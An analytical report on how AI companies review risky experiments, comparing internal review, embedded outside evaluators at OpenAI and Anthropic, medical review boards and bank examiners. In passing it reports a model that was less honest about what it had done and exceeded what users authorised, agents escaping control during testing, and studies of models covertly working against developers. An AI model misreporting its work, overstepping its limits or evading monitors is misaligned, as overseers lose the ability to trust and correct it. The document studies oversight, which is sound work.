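OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Research models stay in sandboxes (closed test environments) inside virtual machines on a network with no internet connection. One reason for strict controls is that a research project can be far larger than anything a customer would run. 日本時事新聞 cites OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working on a single mathematical problem.

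A model's access expands most when employees start using it, since it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security limits and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can detect misconduct, and applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for customers.

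This review fills a gap left by the 2023 deployment board because it examines a model before any public release is planned. It is less useful for capability elicitation, which mostly happens while a model is still in the research stage. A helpful-only version that never leaves the sandbox does not have to pass the review, so protection depends on the sandbox and whichever safety case covers the job.

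It's also unclear how independent the reviews are of the teams that want the model. Under the November document, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board's committee. A development team could read that as permission to consult the group only when a decision looks difficult, which would leave the team to judge which decisions are difficult.

### The case for keeping review inside

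Internal reviewers are quick. The national body that will review dangerous biology in the United States normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, while OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra ready less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Stopping an agent within minutes also requires monitoring by people who are already logged in.

Internal reviewers also know the systems. Someone who works with a company's training software can see that a supposedly sealed environment still needs to fetch software packages, and can ask how it does so. Kumari adds in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training, while they can still fix them, but that it needs independent scrutiny where possible.

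*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives good reasons for leaving some safety research unpublished. An attacker could learn how to defeat a safeguard, and a foreign government or a competitor could use results that also make models more capable. Someone reviewing an elicitation experiment needs those same details. Secrecy therefore justifies limiting review to a few trusted people, but it does not by itself require that the company employ them.

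Internal review has led an AI company to make a costly decision at least once. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model was less honest about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. This is evidence that staff concerns can prevail. It is weaker evidence that they would prevail over hazardous experiments, because a deceptive assistant is also a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal for that reason. A reviewer who wants to stop a test that would speed up a release has no similar commercial argument for doing so.

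*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the break-in to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and added no safeguards. These employees had the speed, knowledge and access that make internal review attractive, but they had no power to stop the tests.

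Outsiders learned of the warning only because the employees showed their messages to journalists. The public can see when a company withholds a model it has announced, but not when a reviewer blocks an experiment. Nor can it see when a reviewer fails to block an experiment that should have been blocked, unless something goes wrong. Even basic facts about staffing can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

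OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and says it will investigate safeguard failures even if they cause no harm. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. In some cases, the group will be deciding whether to disclose the failure of safeguards it recommended.

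## Whether two reviews are independent when one company pays for both

An AI company could set up one committee to review the ethics of its experiments and another to review their security, then choose and pay the members of both and decide what they read. The company would formally have two reviews, but how much protection they give depends on how often one committee objects to a dangerous experiment that the other would have approved.

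### What independence consists of

Who can appoint and dismiss reviewers matters more than who pays them. An employee whom the company cannot remove for three years may find it easier to refuse an experiment than an outside consultant who hopes for another contract next month. A company can also weaken reviewers without dismissing anyone, by moving their work elsewhere. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, is not in dispute. Management could make this change on its own, though it may be a sensible way to organise the work.

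Independence also depends on who controls the information, because reviewers can judge only what they know about. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes friction inside OpenAI over how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable, but the company made the decision, and METR carried out a limited inquiry.

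A reviewer needs to know that an experiment is planned and to have stop power, the authority to block or end it. Either is of little use without the other. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring before the break-in, but they lacked stop power.

A reviewer whom management overrules also needs another way to raise concerns. In medical research, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US health department, inspect IRBs in response to allegations, so a member who thinks the institution has broken the rules can complain to them. A member of an AI company's internal committee has no obvious equivalent. The member could publish the concerns instead, but the company usually controls publication too. Even outside assessors have to negotiate what they can publish. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,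 OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### Checking the same question or different ones

A second review body can add protection in two ways. If both bodies examine the same hazard, one may catch what the other missed, which engineers call redundancy. If they divide the hazards between them, they can cover more hazards, but each hazard gets only one review, and any hazard outside both remits gets none. The American committees for ethics, biosafety and security mostly divide the work.

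Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers propose 100 hazardous experiments and that each of two review bodies misses a fifth of the hazards it checks for. In 60 of the proposals the danger is to participants, which the ethics body checks. In 30 it is misuse of the results, which the security body checks. In the other 10 it is something neither body checks, such as the chance that an AI agent in a cyber exercise might pressure a stranger on the internet. With divided remits, the ethics body misses 12 proposals, the security body misses 6 and nobody examines the last 10, so 28 get through. If both bodies checked all 100 for every kind of danger, each still missing a fifth, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4 would get through.

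A refusal on one ground stops the whole experiment, which also prevents any danger that the other body overlooked. But reviewers ask for changes more often than they refuse. A team can rewrite its consent form to satisfy the ethics body and still have a test network with an open internet connection.

Dividing the work still makes sense where the hazards need different expertise, but two approvals then do not count as two checks on the same hazard.

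### How often both reviewers miss the same hazard

Suppose that two bodies examine the same hazards and each misses a fraction p of the hazardous protocols. A miss here means approving something that the body should have stopped or changed, whether because it overlooked the danger or because it gave way to pressure. If the misses have correlation r, the fraction that both miss is

both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p).

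The term p² is what two unrelated reviewers would miss together. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Multiplying the variance by r gives the covariance, which is the amount by which joint misses exceed p². With p = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Protocols that both bodies miss | Share of one body's misses that the other catches |
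|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

This example is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured p or r for reviewers at AI companies. In it, the benefit of a second body shrinks quickly as r rises. At r = 0.5, the company would do better with a single body that missed only 10%.

A shared deadline can raise r even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose hazardous protocols arrive at a steady rate, and each body misses 10% of them in ordinary weeks but 60% in the one week in five when a release is due. Each body then misses 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of week, both miss the same protocol 1% of the time in ordinary weeks and 36% of the time in release weeks, or 8% overall. That is twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall, and it gives a correlation of r = 0.25.

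Shared information has a similar effect. If both bodies rely on one description written by the team that runs the experiment, a false sentence in it misleads them both. For example, any committee that relied on the prompts for Anthropic's cyber tests would have wrongly concluded that Claude had no internet access. People outside the company can also depend on its account. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier congressional letter had not mentioned the employees' warnings about monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

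A shared employer raises r because both sets of reviewers depend on the company for their careers and money. Reviewers who answer to the same executive, or who own shares in the company, have reason to give in to pressure on the same experiments, those that are holding up an important release. These experiments are likely to involve the most capable models, so the two bodies would be most likely to fail together where failure would do the most harm.

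Asking both bodies to examine everything doesn't fully solve the problem, because one of them will be working outside its field. If the bodies miss different fractions p and q, the joint miss becomes

p·q + r·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)).

Suppose a security body misses 20% of the hazards in cyber tests and an ethics body with no computing expertise misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, 10% of the hazards get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the figure is 20%, so the ethics body catches none of the hazards that the security body misses.

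### An undercover test of commercial ethics boards

In a rare experiment from medical research, separate boards received the same dangerous proposal. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes an undercover investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. GAO's investigators invented a medical-device company whose only physical presence was a mailbox. Its product, a device to help women heal after surgery, matched several of FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, wrote a deliberately vague protocol and sent it to three independent institutional review boards (IRBs), which are private boards outside the organisation whose research they review.

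Two of the boards asked such probing questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards later called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The remaining board asked for a consent form in simpler language, then approved the study 7 to 0. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked the FDA's public database, which listed no such clearance.

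The three boards disagreed about whether the device was safe, so a second opinion could have helped there, but none of them questioned the forged CV or licence. Three boards are far too few to estimate r, and GAO had picked boards that required relatively little initial paperwork, so they may have been laxer than most. Still, the pattern fits the idea that reviewers make the same mistakes mainly about facts that none of them checks.

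*Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) also cites studies that found wide variation in how IRBs interpret regulations and reason about ethical issues. Researchers usually complain about this inconsistency, with good reason, but it makes a second review a better safeguard because boards that reason differently are less likely to miss the same thing.

That advantage disappears if the company can keep asking boards until one approves. If three unrelated boards each miss 20% of hazardous protocols, 0.8% of those protocols get through when all three must approve, but 49% get through when the company can try all three and needs only one approval.

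GAO also set up a fake IRB and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a protocol for adding a clinic to trials that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired. Because that research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. The health department registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for GAO's fake device company without speaking to the applicants. Three of the department's employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month.

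Exposure led the board that approved the device to announce the following month that it would close. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies the board as Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. A commercial board can lose its clients if outsiders find it careless, but an internal committee's only client is its employer.

GAO tested resistance to fraud by strangers, so its results apply only partly to AI companies. An internal reviewer at an AI company often knows the researchers and can inspect the test computers. Such a reviewer is more likely to believe a colleague who is sincerely wrong than to be fooled by a fraud, and GAO did not test for that mistake when it used a forged licence. The FDA claim was also easy to check, whereas no public database records which AI test environments are properly sealed.

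### What inspectors and biosafety staff report

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined the wider system and found little federal inspection. The United States had about 2,300 IRBs. FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which it would need more than 400 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations it oversees. Neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect participants, partly because no validated measures exist.

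Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies with private-equity owners, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of those reviews in 2021, so they reviewed roughly 44% of all such research. (Advarra also approved the Active Site trial.) A company that wants a second commercial review therefore has few companies to choose from. The experts GAO interviewed saw benefits in private investment, such as better-trained staff, but most also worried that the emphasis on profit or speed had made boards less attentive to harm.

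Review board members do not always follow rules on conflicts of interest. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions in which, among those who reported conflicts, 25% had voted on the protocols in question and 20% did not always disclose the conflict, down from 45% in a 2005 survey. These rules concern the conflicts of individual members. Neither the Common Rule nor FDA's regulations require a board to manage its parent organisation's conflicts, which are the kind an AI company has when it reviews its own tests.

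There is less evidence on IBCs. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues) sent a survey to 1,096 biosafety and biosecurity professionals in spring 2024 and received 541 full or partial responses. Public institutions reviewed more experiments outside the scope of the federal dual-use policy than private for-profit institutions did. Institutions with larger biosafety teams reported having more effective ways to report non-compliance, such as anonymous hotlines. Both findings are relevant to a company deciding how much to spend on review, but they rely on staff describing their own institutions, and the survey did not test whether any committee would catch a hazardous experiment.

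Of 445 survey respondents who described their roles, 306 were responsible for both biosafety and biosecurity, 92 for biosafety alone and 14 for biosecurity alone. About 70% spent at least three-quarters of their working time on biosafety, while only about 7% spent that much on biosecurity. Two committees that rely on the same specialist will tend to miss what that person misses, and most of these specialists work mainly on biosafety.

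### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Their case is indirect evidence about reviewers, because none of them sat on a committee that approved experiments. But Korbak had been on the team that worked with METR on its investigation, and Balesni had been pressing for an industry commitment to keep models' reasoning visible to human monitors. Both jobs involved telling OpenAI, and sometimes outsiders, things the company might not welcome.

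ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI also says that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but does not explain how.

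The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff were looking for the source of a press leak about model design when they asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help with its investigation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised contact with Greenblatt, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI's spokesperson said staff were not approved to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

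OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, repeated access to an executive's email. Wang says the company had ignored a request, made nearly a year earlier, to remove that access. The spokesperson said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* quotes their worry that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with outside auditors. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Korbak also told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Korbak has a stake in the dispute, and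 no published survey of OpenAI's staff confirms the account. OpenAI says that staff debate safety every day and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot publish. Either way, the procedure is a problem for independence, because OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation, judged the evidence and chose the penalty. The researchers addressed their letter to the board and to OpenAI's own safety bodies, all inside the company. Reviewers at the company would have learned from the case that contact with outsiders can get them dismissed, but not which contact is forbidden. They would all have learned this at the same time, so a single dismissal can make two committees more cautious together.

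Constantin reports that the House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That promise would be hard to apply without a definition of safety information. Korbak's request for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors is more practical. Anthropic, which has given METR employee-like access, tells staff to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures. A written list protects both the company's secrets and the employees who follow it.

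### Why universities can employ both sides

The best argument for letting one company employ both sets of reviewers is that universities have employed both for decades. A university's reviewers often come from departments with no interest in the project. Working for the same institution as the researchers can also make reviewers more thorough. In GAO's sample of 11 institutional review boards (IRBs), four of the five affiliated with a research institution made routine site visits, compared with two of the six independent ones. When those four affiliated boards reviewed research for other institutions, none of them made routine visits. GAO chose the boards for variety, so they do not represent all IRBs, but the difference suggests that reviewers look more closely at research at their own institution.

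Refusing one project also does a university little harm, because it runs hundreds of others. An AI company may expect most of its revenue to come from one model, and the test under review may be the last thing delaying that model's release.

Universities' reviewers also have outside support that AI companies' internal reviewers mostly lack:

| Support | US university | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | IRBs and IBCs must have them, although an IRB can vote without its outside member present | No general rule puts them on internal review bodies |
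| Government inspection | FDA and OHRP inspect some IRBs and respond to complaints | No routine inspection of how the company reviews experiments |
| Loss of money | Federal agencies can withhold research funds | Lawsuits and lost customers, usually after something has gone wrong |

These supports are weaker than they look. Inspections are too rare for fear of them to explain much of what university committees do. The threat of losing funds probably matters more, because it doesn't depend on frequent inspections and it gives administrators a reason to back a committee that refuses a project, since overruling the committee could endanger grants across the institution. Neither FDA nor OHRP has assessed how well IRBs work, so the university precedent shows that shared employment is widely accepted, but not that it protects anyone.

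AI companies have something like the first support. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, though the committee does not vote on each experiment. Outside assessors now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement with the companies.

California has gone furthest towards a financial penalty. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports one of the main allegations, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that the suit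 singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports the company has published.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count differently, and the state also wants the surrender of profits and an order to change the company's practices, either of which could matter far more. But the state sued after a break-in at another company, whereas a university can lose funding for breaking the review rules themselves, before anyone outside is harmed. The risk of losing funding is much more useful to a committee member trying to stop an experiment next week.

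### Remedies for reviewers who stay on the payroll

Fixed terms would make it harder for a company to remove a reviewer who refuses too many proposals. The company could appoint reviewers for three years and allow earlier dismissal only for defined misconduct, as judged by someone outside management. But the protection ends with the term, so a reviewer who expects to return to an ordinary job at the company still has a reason to please management. Management could also keep a difficult reviewer in the role but stop sending them proposals, so fixed terms work only if reviewers have a right to see the list of planned experiments.

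Some of the independent boards in GAO's sample bar their members from holding shares in the company that runs the board, and keep people responsible for winning business out of meetings. An AI company could likewise pay reviewers without giving them shares and keep product managers off both committees. Some affiliated boards require a member from outside the institution at every meeting, which would close the gap in the federal rule. Some of GAO's experts cautioned that there is no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions or better protection, but adopting them would cost little.

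With pooled funding, several companies would pay into a common fund that employs the reviewers, so that no single company could punish a refusal by cutting a reviewer's salary. This only works if a company cannot reduce its contribution after losing a decision. All the contributors would also still want testing to be quick. Pooling did little to distance the companies from the Active Site trial, where their joint Frontier Model Forum was a funder and was represented on the advisory board.

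Random assignment would stop a company from picking a lenient reviewer. In the earlier example of three boards that each miss 20% of hazardous protocols, a company that can try each board in turn gets 49% of those protocols approved. If a lottery assigns one board and its decision is final, the figure falls to 20%. Finding enough people to draw from is difficult because few qualified reviewers have no ties to the researchers. A lottery among a company's own staff would make reviewers less likely to be friends with the research team, but everyone in the draw would still work for the same company.

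A duty to report vetoes to the board or a regulator would create a record of how often reviewers object and what happens next. It would have to cover withdrawn proposals. GAO's investigators withdrew their protocol from the two review boards that criticized it before any further review, and a real company could do the same to keep a refusal off the record. The duty should also cover decisions where management overruled a reviewer. Even a complete record would be hard to interpret, because a year without vetoes could mean the proposals were safe or the reviewers were timid.

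None of these measures stops the two bodies from relying on the same information, so they also need different sources. The security body could inspect the test network directly while the ethics body interviews the staff who will run the experiment, and each could be required to refer any danger outside its remit to a named person. Separate deadlines would also help, if each body could pause its own while waiting for an answer.

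A company could also test its committees the way GAO tested the commercial boards. Someone outside both committees would plant proposals with known flaws among the real ones and count how many each committee missed and how many both missed. If each missed 20 out of 100, about 4 joint misses would suggest that the committees fail independently, and about 12 would suggest a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The test would take reviewers' time, and the planted proposals would have to be realistic enough that nobody recognised them.

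## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving one team this access. OpenAI signed agreements with assessors in November, but their access is much narrower. Both companies' assessors are employed by other organisations, so the AI company cannot dismiss them as it can its own staff. But the company still decides whom to admit and what they may see, and the agreements differ considerably on both.

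### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its safety decisions but cannot publish all the evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders will therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

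Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. An information barrier within METR also prevents colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the six see.

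Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio's task is to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after a published pilot review of the previous one. The evaluator best qualified to judge a virology experiment therefore has the least freedom to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after this review.

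Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. METR takes no payment and is funded by donations, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, notes that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

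### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources on offer include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
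|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for four months | Redactions, and conditions on using what staff say |
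| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases, for six weeks | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
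| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

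The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what the public can learn about capability elicitation, because helpful-only versions and research prototypes are usually internal-only. If Transluce found a problem with a test of one of these models, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Apollo's terms restrict how it can use information from OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio. thezvi quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines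 to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Two employees warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. Under these terms, an unapproved employee could not privately give Apollo a detailed account of such a warning. Even an approved employee's account might go unpublished, though OpenAI's refusal to confirm it would alert readers. The reason for the rule is that casual remarks can be wrong. But it also lets the company learn early who is talking to Apollo, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information only weeks earlier.

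OpenAI had promised assessors more access than they have. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

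Goodfire's role is the least like a reviewer's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training runs. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do very useful safety work, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as a second opinion on whether an experiment should go ahead.

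### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so the examiners work on the premises to notice dangerous risk-taking early. According to Clubic, Anthropic accepts that the parallel is imperfect.

The biggest difference is legal authority. Under the National Bank Act, federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can use the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. In urgent cases, a temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. Examiners don't issue these orders themselves, but bankers know their agency can. METR has no comparable power at Anthropic,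 and no agency can use such powers on its behalf. If Anthropic refused to show METR a file, METR could publish a complaint or leave.

A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the criticism by allowing METR to publish without permission but do not address the point about revocation.

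In this comparison, money matters less than whether the organization under review can end the arrangement. The agency that supervises national banks gets most of its income from compulsory fees on those banks, but the fees do little harm to its independence because a bank cannot stop paying when it dislikes a finding. Anthropic can end both its contract with Accenture and METR's unpaid access.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six evaluators at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell contrasts this with large banks, which get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, but still considers the arrangement better than none.

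METR's main power is to publish, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Their reports are normally confidential, so the public learns of a problem mainly when the agency issues a formal order. Publishing can embarrass a company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, but it works slowly and cannot interrupt an experiment already running. Legal power doesn't guarantee action either. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

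### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what an outsider with confidential access adds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. According to the report, the models probably lack strong covert abilities and are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment.

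METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access Anthropic had announced five days before. Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

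Agreement on those grounds no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. It also depends on capability elicitation, because the evidence that a model cannot do something comes largely from trying hard to make it do so. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. METR was therefore relying on the results of the kind of experiments that independent review would govern, but had no part in approving those experiments.

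Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. That counts in Anthropic's favour, given how critical the review is, but it isn't conclusive, because reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften a draft before the company sees it. However, METR has a record of disagreeing in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic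 Risk Report* says that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low.

### Conclusions that readers cannot check

Reviewers have to see hazardous methods, but publishing those methods would create an information hazard, so some secrecy is unavoidable. However, the company usually decides what is too sensitive to publish, and readers must trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence needed to test it.

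METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

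Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public wording was not false, but it left out most of the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

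Redactions then limited how much detail METR could give about its own estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, Boston 25 News reports, but he argued that an account of exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. Readers cannot tell which of these reasons explains a particular redaction. The distinction would matter a great deal for an elicitation experiment. A recipe for getting a model to design an evasive DNA sequence should stay secret whatever the company's interests, whereas a company might hide a record of ignored alarms mostly to avoid embarrassment. Labelling each redaction with the category of reason behind it would help readers tell such cases apart.

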